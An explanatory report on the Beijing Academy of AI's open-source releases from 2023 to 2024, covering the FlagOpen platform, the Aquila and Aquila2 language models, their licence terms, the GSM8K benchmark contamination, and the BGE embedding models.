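# The Beijing Academy of AI's open-source model strategy, 2023 to 2024

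## Why BAAI turned to open releases, and the FlagOpen platform

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit laboratory in Beijing that builds and studies large AI models. In 2023 it began giving away models, training data and software for anyone to use, including companies. It did this through FlagOpen, a platform it launched on 28 February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. BAAI released Aquila, a family of Chinese-English language models, in June and BGE, a family of models for searching text, in August. It calls all of these releases "open source", although the term fits some better than others.

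### The academy and its Wu Dao models

BAAI opened on 14 November 2018 at an event attended by China's science minister and the mayor of Beijing. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, became its first dean. The academy was under the "direction and support" of the governments of Beijing and its Haidian district, according to *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (Deng, 2018). *AI Politics Is Local* (DigiChina, 2020) lists its other backers as Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and five companies: Baidu, ByteDance, Megvii, Meituan-Dianping and Xiaomi. The government was to supply money and public data.

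The Zhiyuan Plan, the programme behind the academy, already listed an open-source platform for Beijing among its tasks. Openness also suited BAAI because it had no product to sell and so lost little by giving a model away. Huang defined BAAI's job as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do", as Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab reported in *Huang Tiejun* (2025).

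BAAI called its first large models Wu Dao, roughly "road to awareness". More than 100 scientists worked on Wu Dao 1.0, which consisted of four models. Wen Yuan, a language model, had 2.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Wen Lan, which combined pictures and text, had 1 billion, and Wen Hui, which generated text, had 11.3 billion, according to the AI news site Synced (2021). Wen Su predicted the structure of biological molecules.

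Accounts differ on when Wu Dao 1.0 and 2.0 were launched. Some date Wu Dao 1.0 to 11 January 2021, but BAAI's announcement that day concerned Wen Hui. On 22 March, Xinhua's *Beijing launches China's first super-large intelligent model system* (2021) treated the full set as a recent launch, and Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* also puts version 1.0 in March. Sources date Wu Dao 2.0 to either 31 May or 1 June 2021. The June date is better supported, because Hua (2021), in *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布*, reported the launch from BAAI's conference that day.

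Wu Dao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, but that ratio overstates its advantage. GPT-3 uses all its parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word), while Wu Dao 2.0 was a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks.

In 2021 BAAI released only parts of this work. It published FastMoE, the software for training mixture-of-experts models, and an early Chinese language model called CPM. It also released about 200 gigabytes of a training corpus of about 3 terabytes, according to *WuDaoCorpora* (2021). For the Wu Dao models more broadly, Synced reported a plan to let companies and individuals send requests through interfaces. Zhang Hongjiang, then BAAI's chairman, compared large models to power plants that turn data into intelligence for a whole society. Under this approach, users would receive a model's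 output but not the model itself. BAAI began releasing the large models themselves in 2023.

### Weights, base models and licences

An open model is released as a file of weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. A base model has learned from general text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Further training on instructions and dialogues turns it into a chat model, like those used in ChatGPT. Lin Yonghua, BAAI's vice-president and chief engineer, likened the first stage to an undergraduate degree and the second to training for a job. Between the two, a company in medicine or law may train the model on specialist text, which she compared to graduate school.

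An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence says and whether or not the training data are public. Open source in the strict sense also requires a licence that does not restrict who may use the work or for what. In *open source milestones*, a review of 2023 by the Chinese open-source association Kaiyuanshe, the commentator Guo Xue pointed out that the licences of supposedly open-source models limit some uses. A company may therefore be able to download a model but have no right to put it in a product.

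### Huang's "Linux" of large models

Cheng (2023) reported in *China to launch large-scale model systems amid ChatGPT boom* that FlagOpen belonged to a Ministry of Science and Technology project for open-source platforms that had run since 2021. Its origin therefore predates ChatGPT, although it looked like a response when BAAI presented it amid the excitement over the chatbot. At the launch, BAAI counted more than 30 universities and research institutes as partners.

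Huang wanted the platform to become the Linux of large models. Competing companies and thousands of programmers maintain the Linux operating system together, and no single firm can withdraw or close it. He contrasted this with Android, whose code is largely public but whose direction Google decides, and rejected "an open source controlled by a certain enterprise". A few weeks later, he told Haixia Dushi Bao (2023) that large models might become the next operating system, taking over most of the computing that phones and PCs now do, and that the industry would spend ten years competing over the surrounding software. On that view, whoever owned the model layer would have power over everyone who built on it.

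He returned to the theme in June 2023 at BAAI's annual conference, where Sam Altman of OpenAI opened a forum on safety. Huang announced Wu Dao 3.0 there. It was a collection rather than a single giant model, and consisted of a set of vision models, a set of models that combine text and images, a testing system, and Aquila. BAAI described all the models as fully open source. According to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), Huang said that no single institution or company monopolises large-model technology.

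The Linux comparison works better for FlagOpen's software than for its models. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can fix a few lines and send the fix back, which benefits every later user. Nobody repairs a model's seven billion weights that way. Users of an open-weight model mostly make their own versions, private or public, and leave the original unchanged. Guo Xue asked whether community collaboration still exists for such models. Open weights still protect users from a supplier who cuts them off, which is part of what Huang wanted.

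### Lin's economic case

Lin made a plainer argument in a Shanghai lecture on 20 June 2023, which Li (2023) edited for the newspaper *Wenhui Daily* under the title *大模型引领AI新十年，如何潮涨不落*. She said a model of 30 billion parameters costs about 20 million yuan (then some 2.8 million US dollars), including data, computing, staff and testing. Computing alone costs 100,000 yuan a day, she said, and a model above 100 billion parameters costs 40 million yuan or more in total. She compared base models to the processor in a computer, which is expensive to develop and decisive for everything that runs on it.

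Lin's worry came from the previous AI boom. Image-recognition start-ups multiplied in the 2010s, but the number of newly funded AI companies then fell from a peak of 4,000 to between 600 and 700 in 2020. She concluded that a technology spreads only if ordinary firms can afford to adapt it.

Between January and May 2023, by Lin's count, developers abroad released 39 open language models, and 16 of them (41 per cent) allowed direct commercial use. Chinese developers released 11, and only one, a chat model, allowed it. She counted only five base models abroad and two in China, Fudan University's MOSS and Tsinghua's CPM-Bee. Lin gave no source for these counts, which don't measure quality, and she was speaking eleven days after BAAI had released Aquila to fill this gap. Still, a Chinese company that wanted a base model it could sell products on had very few options. In Lin's view, the foreign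 models were a partial solution at best, because much Chinese knowledge cannot enter a model through translation.

She concluded that one openly licensed base model would spare many companies the cost of building the same thing. If ten firms each spend 20 million yuan training a 30-billion-parameter base model, the total is 200 million yuan. If one lab trains the model and publishes it, the total is 20 million, a saving of 180 million.

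That figure is an upper limit because it assumes that all ten firms would otherwise have trained a model. If only three would have, the saving falls to 40 million. The other seven also gain a model they could never have paid for, but avoided spending doesn't measure that benefit. Each firm must still pay for specialist training, instruction tuning and the computers that run the model for its customers. Someone, in this case a state-backed lab, must also pay the first 20 million, and pay it again when the model becomes outdated.

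Sharing one base model also has drawbacks that are harder to measure in yuan. If ten firms build on it instead of each training their own, fewer teams learn how to train a model, the results vary less, and all ten firms inherit the shared model's weaknesses. Lin herself stressed that the base model largely determines the knowledge and values of whatever others build on it. The case for sharing therefore depends on how good the shared model is.

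### What the tools do

FlagOpen provides software for building, testing and running the models. Developers start with FlagAI, a library for loading, training and adapting large models. BAAI's *FlagAI-Open* lists the library's host as LF AI & Data, a branch of the Linux Foundation, so at least this part of FlagOpen is hosted outside BAAI. FlagScale handles large-scale training by splitting one model across hundreds or thousands of chips and synchronizing them.

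FlagEval, the testing system, contained 22 datasets with 84,433 questions at its launch in June 2023. BAAI arranged the tests in a grid of more than 30 capabilities, five tasks and four categories of measurement, which gives the 600 or more dimensions it advertised. Computers mark the questions that have fixed answers, and people judge free writing. BAAI's own models also went through a last step, in which staff who had not worked on development posed as members of the public and asked the model hostile or awkward questions. Lin acknowledged that human marks vary and that many exam questions had already leaked into training data. Another weakness is that BAAI both builds models and runs the tests, and in the same lecture Lin cited FlagEval results in favour of BAAI's own chat model.

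FlagPerf tests chips instead of models, running the same job on different makers' hardware so that buyers can compare speed and results. Huawei was an early partner, and MindSpore's *Ascend AI Works with FlagOpen to Promote Foundation Model Ecosystem Innovation* reported "excellent performance" for its Ascend chips on ResNet50, without giving a number. ResNet50 is a small image classifier from 2015, so the result is weak evidence of how well the chips would train a large language model. More relevantly, Huawei also reported that Aquila could be trained on Ascend machines.

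FlagGems came later and works at a lower level of the software. A neural network is a long sequence of operators, elementary calculations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Most developers rely on operators written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which run only on Nvidia chips. BAAI wrote its versions in Triton, an open language that a compiler can translate for different makers' hardware. It began in December 2023 with FlagAttention, two operators for the step in which a model relates the words of a text to one another. ChinaZ's *智源发布FlagAttention算子集 适配多种大模型训练芯片* (2023) reported that BAAI aimed to make it cheaper to move a model between chips. FlagGems extends the method to general operators.

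### Many chips, under export controls

This mattered to Chinese developers because US export controls limited which chips they could buy. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, the leading chips for training large models. Nvidia designed slower versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, but the United States restricted those as well a year later. BAAI itself depended on such hardware. It trained Tele-FLM, a series of language models it made with China Telecom, on 112 servers of A800s.

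Chinese alternatives existed, but each chipmaker had its own software. Running ten models on eight kinds of chip would therefore take 80 separate adaptations, while a common software layer would reduce that to 18, because each model and each chip would need connecting to it only once. Real projects take more work than that, since an operator that runs on a chip may still run slowly until someone tunes it. Portable software can make it practical to switch chips when the preferred supplier disappears, though it doesn't increase the supply of chips.

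In March 2025 the US government put BAAI itself on the Entity List, which means that suppliers need a licence to send it any item subject to US export rules. The government accused BAAI of acquiring American goods to support China's military modernisation (Federal Register, 2025). BAAI denied this and said its research was publicly accessible (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). That is a fair reply to a charge of secrecy, but it doesn't settle the question of military use, since an army can also download a public model.

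### FlagOpen 2.0 and FlagOS

By June 2024, when BAAI presented FlagOpen 2.0, the project's focus had shifted towards this lower layer. The new version covered models, data, algorithms, evaluation and systems, and FlagEval had expanded to cover images, audio and video. Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024) reported BAAI's counts of over 47.55 million downloads for models, more than 510,000 for code and nearly 90,000 for its 57 datasets. Automated systems download the same files repeatedly, so these counts don't measure the number of users.

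The main novelty was FlagOS, which bundled FlagScale, FlagGems, FlagPerf and BAAI's cluster-management software into something like an operating system for a data centre. BAAI said the system had served more than 50 teams on eight kinds of chip and over 4,600 processors. FlagScale could train one model across a mixture of chips at more than 85 per cent of the theoretical best speed. It had also kept a mixture-of-experts model training for over 40 days on 1,024 domestic processors. Synced calls this a trillion-parameter model, but the label 8x16B implies at most 128 billion. FlagGems had 66 of the 127 operators that mainstream models need, and BAAI promised the rest by the end of the year.

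FlagOS has since become the main focus of the work. Twenty-three institutions jointly produced version 2.0, released in March 2026, according to CCTV's *China-AI Open-source System/Release* (2026). This collaboration is closer to Huang's idea of shared development than anything in the 2023 launch. The promotional article *智源众智FlagOS 2.2让前沿模型与多元算力协同演进* (2026) reported 1,454 public operators by version 2.2, that September. Moving a model to different hardware need not reduce its accuracy much. BAAI's *GLM-5.2-Zhenwu-FlagOS* gives one Chinese model's score on a test of graduate-level science as 85.85 with Nvidia hardware and 84.62 on Zhenwu, a Chinese chip.

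Adoption is the harder part. Lin told Gao (2026), in *AI·具身会客厅|对话智源研究院副院长林咏华*, that FlagOS by then covered 21 chip makers, and that one or two engineers could connect a maker's chips to the main AI frameworks in two to three weeks. But she said many Chinese developers still used CUDA out of habit and did not know of an alternative.

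## The Aquila and Aquila2 language models and their licence

BAAI offered Aquila as the base model for the kind of sharing Lin proposed. BAAI published two generations of the model between June 2023 and August 2024, in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

### The releases

The first generation, released in June 2023, consisted of Aquila-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters; AquilaChat-7B, a chat model; and AquilaCode-7B, a model for writing code. About 40 per cent of the training text was Chinese, according to BAAI's description, as copied in AlphaNeural's *AquilaSQL 7B*. AquilaChat could pass a request to another model, such as the image generator AltDiffusion.

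In its first description, copied in AlphaNeural's *Aquila 7B*, BAAI also promised a larger chat model, AquilaChat-33B, built on a base model called Aquila-33B. The base model appeared more than fourteen months later. BAAI (2024) uploaded the model's licence to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, on 28 August 2024. BAAI's *Aquila-33B* page had no description of the model while the upload was under way. The release hardly mattered by then, because BAAI had published a newer model of almost the same size the previous autumn.

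BAAI released that newer model, Aquila2-34B, on 12 October 2023 with a 7-billion-parameter version, according to the copy of its release notes on Trendshift. Each size came as a base model, a chat model and a chat model for long texts. An improved 34B followed on 25 October, and at the end of November BAAI added an experimental model, Aquila2-70B-Expr.

*Aquila2 Technical Report* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave the full account of how BAAI had built these models only in August 2024. For the ten months before that, companies could use Aquila2-34B but knew little about its training. According to the report, the 34B model lost little accuracy when its builders stored each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. This cuts the model from about 68 gigabytes to about 17, which fits on a single good graphics card. The result is relevant to Lin's hope that ordinary firms could afford such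 models.

Few people use the models now. BAAI's *AquilaChat2-34B* page showed 848 downloads for the preceding month in May 2026.

### How BAAI trained Aquila2

BAAI changed the mixture of training texts during training, in three phases, whereas most developers at the time chose one mixture in advance and kept to it. The 34B model began with 523 billion tokens, mostly of web text, from which it learned how language works. In the second phase, of 1,053 billion tokens, BAAI reduced the share of web text and added textbooks, academic datasets and collections of instructions. The last 298 billion tokens included exercises, or task data, for which BAAI turned factual texts into questions and answers, some with multiple-choice options and some preceded by worked examples.

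BAAI had settled on this order by trial and error on 7B models. It first gave encyclopaedias and other high-quality sources extra weight, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3, but the model learned slowly. It then tried a mixture with 82 per cent web text, but after about a trillion tokens the model had still learned too little from the sources richest in knowledge. Training on those sources alone was unstable, so BAAI mixed web text back in.

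To help choose the balance of languages, Zhang and colleagues trained small models of 1.3 billion parameters on different mixtures and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss was lowest with two or three English tokens for each Chinese one. That is a weak reason to prefer English, since a mixture can have a lower loss simply because its text is easier to predict. BAAI also considered test results when it set the final proportions.

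The team used a monitoring program to decide when to change the training data. The program tracked the loss, the scores on a set of tests, and the weights. It measured the spread of the weights in each layer, which gives a curve from the first layer of the model to the last, and calculated how far this curve had moved between two saved copies of the model, per billion tokens of training. Smaller movements meant the model was stabilizing. When progress slowed, the team added new data or changed the proportions.

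Zhang and colleagues credit this system with making training more efficient, citing sharp falls in loss after changes of data. But loss may fall only because the new text is more predictable. They concede this in one case, late in the 34B model's training, when the loss dropped steeply but the test scores did not change. They report no second 34B model trained on a fixed mixture, so nobody can tell how much changing the data helped.

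BAAI trained the 34B model on 512 Nvidia A100 chips, using its FlagScale software. Each chip processed about 666 tokens a second, so the whole training run would take roughly 64 days without interruptions.

BAAI used both A100s and A800s for the 70B model, and the published settings imply 768 chips in all. The chips work in step, so each must finish its share before the next step can begin. BAAI's A100s had 40 gigabytes of memory and its A800s had 80, but the A800s exchanged data more slowly within a server, so dividing the work evenly would leave some chips idle. Zhang and colleagues say they used special strategies to handle this but don't describe them. Both chips run Nvidia's CUDA software, which made combining them easier than combining chips from different makers, which BAAI attempted later.

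### What the scores showed

In BAAI's own comparison, its 34B model had the highest average score over 20 tests, at 72.20, ahead of Meta's Llama 2 70B (67.98) and Alibaba's Qwen-14B (67.71). It was also trained on fewer tokens than either. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues give the 34B's average as 68.09, which can't be right because it is lower than both the English average (68.63) and the Chinese average (76.56) they report for the model. The 20 individual scores average 72.20.

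Those individual scores also change the comparison with Llama 2. The published English averages can be reproduced only by including OCNLI, a test of reasoning about Chinese sentences. If OCNLI is counted as a Chinese test instead, Llama 2 70B is slightly ahead in English. Llama 2 has no score for two tests, a translation test and a set of Chinese exam questions, so the last two columns below leave those out for every model.

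| Base model | Training tokens | Published average | Ten English tests | Eight Chinese tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquila2-34B | 1.87 trillion | 72.20 | 67.5 | 79.3 |
| Aquila2-70B | 1.27 trillion | 66.51 | 62.6 | 74.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion | 67.98 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Qwen-14B | 3 trillion | 67.71 | 64.9 | 71.7 |

The 34B model roughly matched a model twice its size in English and beat it by more than 11 points in Chinese. This was a useful result for a Chinese company in late 2023, if the scores reflected real ability.

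The 70B was disappointing by comparison, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a limited budget. It saw 922 billion tokens in the first two phases, while the 34B saw 1,576 billion, although a larger model usually needs more text. A trial run also showed that switching abruptly to the 34B's final data mixture made the under-trained 70B worse, so BAAI used a compromise mixture. Three tests account for more than half of the 70B's shortfall: MMLU and CMMLU, which contain exam questions in English and Chinese respectively, and a news classification test.

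The 70B chat model did better at reasoning, averaging 75.0 on six tests, against 70.0 for the 34B and 81.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4. These results are shaky. The scores move in steps of a thirtieth, which suggests each test had only 30 questions, and another table in the same report gives the 34B chat model 58.3 on what appears to be the same set.

The task data in the second and third phases creates a more general difficulty, because exercises that resemble a test can raise the score on that test without making the model much better at anything else. BAAI's own figures show this. Zhang and colleagues tuned the 34B on general instructions and tested it on easy and hard versions of the same kinds of task, such as equations with one unknown and with two. They then added training examples of those kinds of task. The 34B's score rose from 57.9 to 70.4 on the easy version but only from 54.0 to 56.1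 on the hard version. The 70B's score on the hard version fell.

*Skywork* (2023), a paper on a competing Chinese-English model, describes a starker case. The model's developers trained an early, weak version of it on a billion tokens of test-like material, a tiny amount by the standards of the field. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 6.9 to 40.7, but the model became worse at predicting ordinary Chinese and English text.

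Some of Aquila2's results suggest that its training included practice material for particular tests. On OCNLI the 34B scored 79.9 and the 70B 81.5, while no other developer's model reached 63. The improved 34B of 25 October gained 28 per cent on OCNLI over the version released thirteen days earlier, and 18 per cent on a test of matching Chinese sentences, according to the copy of BAAI's announcement on Proginn (2024). Practice material would explain such gains better than a general improvement would, though BAAI did not say what caused them.

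A fairer test uses text that no model can have seen. *Skywork* measured how well 13 models predicted Chinese web pages published after 1 September 2023. Aquila2-34B came eleventh, behind several models a fifth of its size. A rival ran this comparison and its own model came first, and predicting web pages is not the same as answering questions. Even so, it is hard to explain why the 34B came first in BAAI's table and eleventh here unless task data accounts for a good part of its lead in BAAI's table.

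### The GSM8K contamination

GSM8K contains about 8,500 word problems for schoolchildren, divided into a training part, which developers may use to train their models, and a test part of 1,319 problems. Aquila2-34B's training data also included the test problems and their answers, a clear case of benchmark contamination.

Researchers outside the academy found signs that Aquila2-34B had been trained on GSM8K test questions. The *Skywork* team had GPT-4 write new problems in the style of GSM8K and measured each model's loss on these and on the real test. A model trained on neither should have about the same loss on both. For most models the difference was below 0.1. Aquila2-34B had a loss of 1.29 on the new problems and 0.78 on the real ones, a difference of 0.51. The next largest difference was 0.11. The paper called this an anomaly worth studying and made no accusation.

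It appeared at the end of October 2023, at about the time BAAI was withdrawing the score. That month, lucasjin (2023) complained about an Aquila2 model in a Hugging Face thread titled *效果非常非常差* ("the results are very, very bad"). BAAI replied that its own trials before release had gone better and asked for the example. In another reply, it mentioned that it had removed GSM8K from the published results. It is unclear which side noticed the problem first.

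On 16 November, BAAI explained on its *Aquila2-34B* (2023) page that the questions had come from a mathematical dataset of more than 2 million samples, which contained the entire GSM8K test. A team that BAAI had often worked with had recommended the dataset. It had gone through routine checks for duplicates and quality, but nobody had checked it for test questions. BAAI said it was searching all 2 trillion tokens of its training data for other tests and had so far found nothing from MMLU or CMMLU.

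In a later version of the note, on the 34B chat model's page, BAAI reports that the search was complete. It lists 21 tests that it looked for, which are the 20 in the technical report's table plus a Chinese exam called C-Eval. BAAI implies that the search found nothing but doesn't say so. It also did not explain its method, which matters because a search for exact matches misses reworded or translated questions.

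BAAI still told its users more than many developers did. It disclosed the test and the number of questions affected and admitted its mistake, but did not name the dataset or the partner. In May 2024, *Add Aquila model series which have gsm8k test set contamination*, a submission by the volunteer bpHigh, added the 34B model and its chat version to a public register of contaminated models. BAAI's statement was the only evidence needed. However, deleting a score does not undo a model's training on the test questions. In August 2024, Zhang and colleagues were still advising readers to leave Aquila2's GSM8K results out of any comparison.

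BAAI's case was extreme, but it was not the only developer with a problem. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, compared how well 31 open models predicted real mathematics problems and reworded copies of them. They concluded that about half the models may have been trained on the training parts of the tests. This is permissible, but it makes comparisons unfair when developers don't disclose it. Because the method compares results on the training and test parts, it can miss a model that has memorised both equally well.

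### The licence

BAAI released Aquila's code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but released the weights, which a company needs to use the model, under its own Aquila Model Licence Agreement. Accounts that describe the Aquila models as Apache-licensed confuse the two licences. The same confusion affects models derived from Aquila2. PaddleNLP's *Aquila2-34B-Chat* gives Apache 2.0 as the licence for a chat model made from the 34B model's weights, which conflicts with BAAI's terms unless BAAI agreed to it.

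The agreement begins by allowing anyone to use the models free of charge, including in commercial products. Lin had found this permission to be rare among Chinese models, and for most companies it was the most important clause.

In return, users must obey the law of any nation, and of China in particular. Companies must already obey the law where they operate, but the clause makes breaking that law a breach of the licence too, and it extends Chinese law to people whom it would not otherwise reach. A French publisher that used Aquila to write about a subject banned in China could lose its right to use the model without breaking any French law. Nobody could comply with the laws of all nations at once, so the clause, read literally, gives BAAI a good deal of discretion over whom to pursue.

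Anyone who distributes the models or a modified version must do so under the same terms. Many true open-source licences have a similar rule to keep later versions free. In the Aquila licence, the rule also extends the restrictions to people who have never dealt with BAAI.

The agreement also includes an indemnity, which requires users to cover the cost of any claim against BAAI that arises from their activities. Apache 2.0 also protects a program's author from liability, but it doesn't require ordinary users to cover the author's costs. A large company can insure against this risk, but it could lead the small firms that Lin had in mind to choose another model.

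The licence allows BAAI to revise the terms and report violations to the authorities. Disputes go to Chinese courts. The right to revise the terms is hard to reconcile with Huang's comparison to Linux. BAAI cannot take back files that people have already downloaded, but a company that has built a product on the model cannot be sure that later terms will still allow it. There is no sign that BAAI ever used its right of revision against anyone.

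The Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit, maintains the strict definition of open source and approves licences that meet it. It has not approved BAAI's agreement, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *AquilaChat* entry. The definition rules out restrictions on use like those in the agreement, and the duty to follow Chinese law everywhere would be enough to disqualify it. Aquila is better described as a family of open-weight models that companies may use commercially.

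The 70B model may have slightly different terms. The early file list of *Aquila2-70B-Expr* shows that BAAI first uploaded it with the ordinary Aquila agreement, but the model's description later referred to a separate "BAAI Aquila 70B Model Licence Agreement". On the Chinese page for the 70B chat model, BAAI links to the separate agreement under the ordinary agreement's name, which suggests that the terms are the same. A company using the 70B model would still have to follow the separate agreement.

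Aquila2 was more open in other respects than in its licence. The European Open Source AI Index, a Dutch-supported database, assesses the 70B chat model part by part. It found that the weights of both the base and chat models were available, as was the training code, although the code had little documentation. The technical report describes the hardware and thoroughly outlines the sources of the pretraining data, but it doesn't identify the instructions used to turn the base model into a chat model, and it has not been peer reviewed. An outside team could therefore run and alter Aquila2 and learn a good deal about how BAAI made it, but could not rebuild the chat model from what BAAI had published.

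## BGE embeddings and the open datasets

BGE (BAAI General Embeddings), a family of small text-search models, is BAAI's most widely used release on FlagOpen. BAAI released BGE more openly than Aquila. It published the weights, code and training data, and the licence imposes almost no conditions.

### How an embedding model finds a passage

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The large BGE model produces 1,024 numbers for each text. The principle is the same with three:

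| Text | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Question: How long is a passport valid? | (1, 2, 2) |
| Passage A: Adult travel documents expire after ten years. | (2, 1, 2) |
| Passage B: Report a stolen passport to the police. | (2, 2, −1) |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The calculation multiplies the numbers pair by pair, adds the products, and divides the total by the lengths of both lists. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 3 for all three texts here. For passage A, the products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and 8/9 is 0.89. For passage B, they add up to 2 + 4 − 2 = 4, and 4/9 is 0.44. The search therefore returns passage A, although only passage B contains the word "passport".

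In practice, the scores for right and wrong passages are usually closer together than one might expect. In a BAAI example reproduced in Codesota's *BGE-M3*, two questions score 0.63 and 0.68 against the passages that answer them and 0.35 against the wrong ones.

Companies use retrieval-augmented generation to give a language model information that was not in its training data, such as their own manuals or contracts. A program cuts the documents into passages and stores an embedding for each. When someone asks a question, the program computes the question's embedding, finds the nearest passages and inserts them into the language model's prompt. If the search finds the wrong passages, even a very good language model may lack the facts it needs.

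The embedding model condenses each passage before the question is known, so it can lose a detail the question depends on. Many systems therefore pass the best candidates to a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and a passage together. BAAI also publishes rerankers.

### The training pairs and the benchmark

*C-Pack* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first BGE models and the resources behind them. The team, from BAAI, Hugging Face and three universities, first posted the paper in September 2023. Most good embedding models at the time were built for English, and Chinese developers had no large public training set or common test.

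The training set, C-MTP, consists of pairs of related texts. About 100 million came from unlabelled sources, chiefly the Wudao corpus that BAAI had built for its earlier models, along with the question-and-answer site Zhihu, online encyclopaedias and news sites. The team used the structure of web pages to form these pairs, matching titles with articles and questions with answers. Some pairs were poor matches, so the team scored each with an existing model, Text2Vec-Chinese, and discarded those below 0.43. Another part of C-MTP has 838,465 pairs from existing datasets, most of them labelled by people. The team also released 200 million English pairs.

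The benchmark, C-MTEB, combines 35 public datasets in six kinds of task. Retrieval means finding relevant documents in a large collection, and re-ranking means putting a short list of candidates in order. A third task compares the model's similarity scores for sentence pairs with human ratings. The other three are sorting texts into categories, deciding whether two sentences have a certain relationship, and grouping texts by subject. A model's overall score is its average over all the datasets.

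### How BAAI trained BGE

In the first of three training stages, the team damaged texts from the Wudao corpus and had the model turn each one into a single embedding. A second, much smaller network then had to restore the original text from it. The small network could restore little without a good embedding, so the model learned to put as much of the text's content into the embedding as possible.

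The second stage used the 100 million pairs and contrastive learning, which pulls related texts together and pushes unrelated ones apart. For a text *p* and its true partner *q*, the loss is:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(p,q)/\tau}}{e^{s(p,q)/\tau} + \sum_{q'} e^{s(p,q')/\tau}}$$

Here *s* is the similarity of two embeddings, each *q′* is a wrong partner, and τ, the temperature, sets how strongly differences in similarity count. Suppose *p* is the passport question, *q* is passage A and passage B is the only wrong partner. With a temperature of 0.1, the loss is about 0.01. If the two similarities were reversed, the loss would be about 4.5, and training would change the weights to reduce it. With a temperature of 1, the two losses would be 0.50 and 0.94, so the mistake would have much less effect.

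The wrong partners came from the other pairs in the same batch, the group of examples that the model processes at once. In a batch of 19,200 pairs, each text had 19,199 wrong partners. Increasing the batch from 256 pairs to 19,200 raised the retrieval score from 57.3 to 63.9, although the score for grouping texts fell by almost two points.

The third stage used the labelled pairs. The team added a short instruction to each query, such as a request to search for relevant passages, so that the model could tell the tasks apart. It also gave each pair a "hard negative", a wrong text that resembles the right one.

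### A lead on BAAI's own benchmark

BGE's large model averaged 63.96 on C-MTEB, compared with 57.79 for M3E, the best earlier Chinese model, and 53.02 for OpenAI's Ada-002. Xiao and colleagues describe the lead over earlier Chinese models as more than 10 per cent in relative terms, and the lead over M3E was 6.2 points. The large model also led the multilingual version of E5, a model from Microsoft researchers, by 5.1 points. The smallest BGE model, with 24 million parameters, scored slightly higher than M3E.

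BAAI built both the benchmark and the model that led it. It chose the benchmark's datasets from existing public ones and trained BGE on some of the same collections. CMNLI, DuReader and T2-Ranking, the three Chinese datasets that Xiao and colleagues name when introducing the benchmark, all appear in BGE's labelled training data. Even if BAAI used only the training parts of these datasets, this gave BGE an advantage over rivals that had not seen such material.

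In the team's own experiments, BGE averaged 59.00 before the final stage of training, which used labelled data. That was almost the same as multilingual E5 at 58.84, which suggests that nearly all of BGE's lead over that model came from the final stage. The largest gain from that stage was 17 points, in judging the relationship between two sentences, a task closely related to the labelled data. The special first stage and the added instructions each contributed less than one point. A company whose documents differ from these datasets can expect a smaller benefit than the headline figure.

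The English results are a somewhat more independent check because BAAI did not create MTEB, the English benchmark, although Niklas Muennighoff, who led its development, co-authored *C-Pack*. The large English BGE model averaged 64.23 over 56 datasets, compared with 63.13 for its closest rival, GTE. The BGE team reported these results too. Other developers did at least accept the Chinese benchmark as a common test, and had made more than 100 submissions to it by April 2024.

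### What BGE-M3 added

BAAI released BGE-M3 in early 2024. The first BGE models came in separate Chinese and English versions, while M3 handles more than 100 languages. It can match a question in one language with a document in another, and it accepts up to 8,192 tokens, enough for a long report.

It also combines three search methods that had usually required separate models (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2024, *M3-Embedding*). Dense retrieval compares one embedding for the question with one for the passage, as in the passport example. Sparse retrieval weights each token by importance, multiplies the two weights for each token that appears in both texts, and adds up the products. It would have chosen the wrong passage about passports, but it is useful for product codes and rare names, where the exact word matters. Multi-vector retrieval keeps an embedding for every token, finds the best match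 in the passage for each token of the question, and averages the results. This is more precise but requires much more computing and storage. A search system can use the first two methods to find candidates and a weighted sum of all three scores to rank them.

The three methods can interfere with one another during training. To address this, Chen and colleagues trained each method to match the combined score, which is usually more accurate than any single method's score.

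The team first trained M3 on 1.2 billion pairs of texts in 194 languages. Few datasets contained questions about long documents, so the team created more training data by picking random paragraphs from long articles and having GPT-3.5, a closed model from OpenAI, write questions about them.

On MIRACL, a test of search in 18 languages, M3's dense retrieval averaged 69.2, against 66.6 for multilingual E5 and 54.9 for OpenAI's newer embedding model. It beat every earlier model in the comparison in all languages except English and Hindi. Other researchers had built MIRACL, so BAAI did not control the questions this time, but it had again trained M3 on the benchmark's training data.

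### The licence and the datasets

BAAI releases BGE-M3 under the MIT licence, according to its *bge-m3* page. The licence lets anyone use, copy, change, combine and sell the work, without warranty, as long as they include the copyright notice and licence text with any copies they pass on. Unlike the Aquila agreement, it does not restrict what people may use the model for or let BAAI change the terms later. A company can build M3 into a closed product without asking or telling anyone. BGE-M3's licence therefore meets the strict definition of open source.

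BAAI published BGE's training pairs, a practice that became less common. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with disclosed, available training data accounted for 79 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 but only 39 per cent in 2025. The pairs were probably the most valuable part of the release for other developers, since BAAI's experiments showed that good data improved the model more than refinements in method did.

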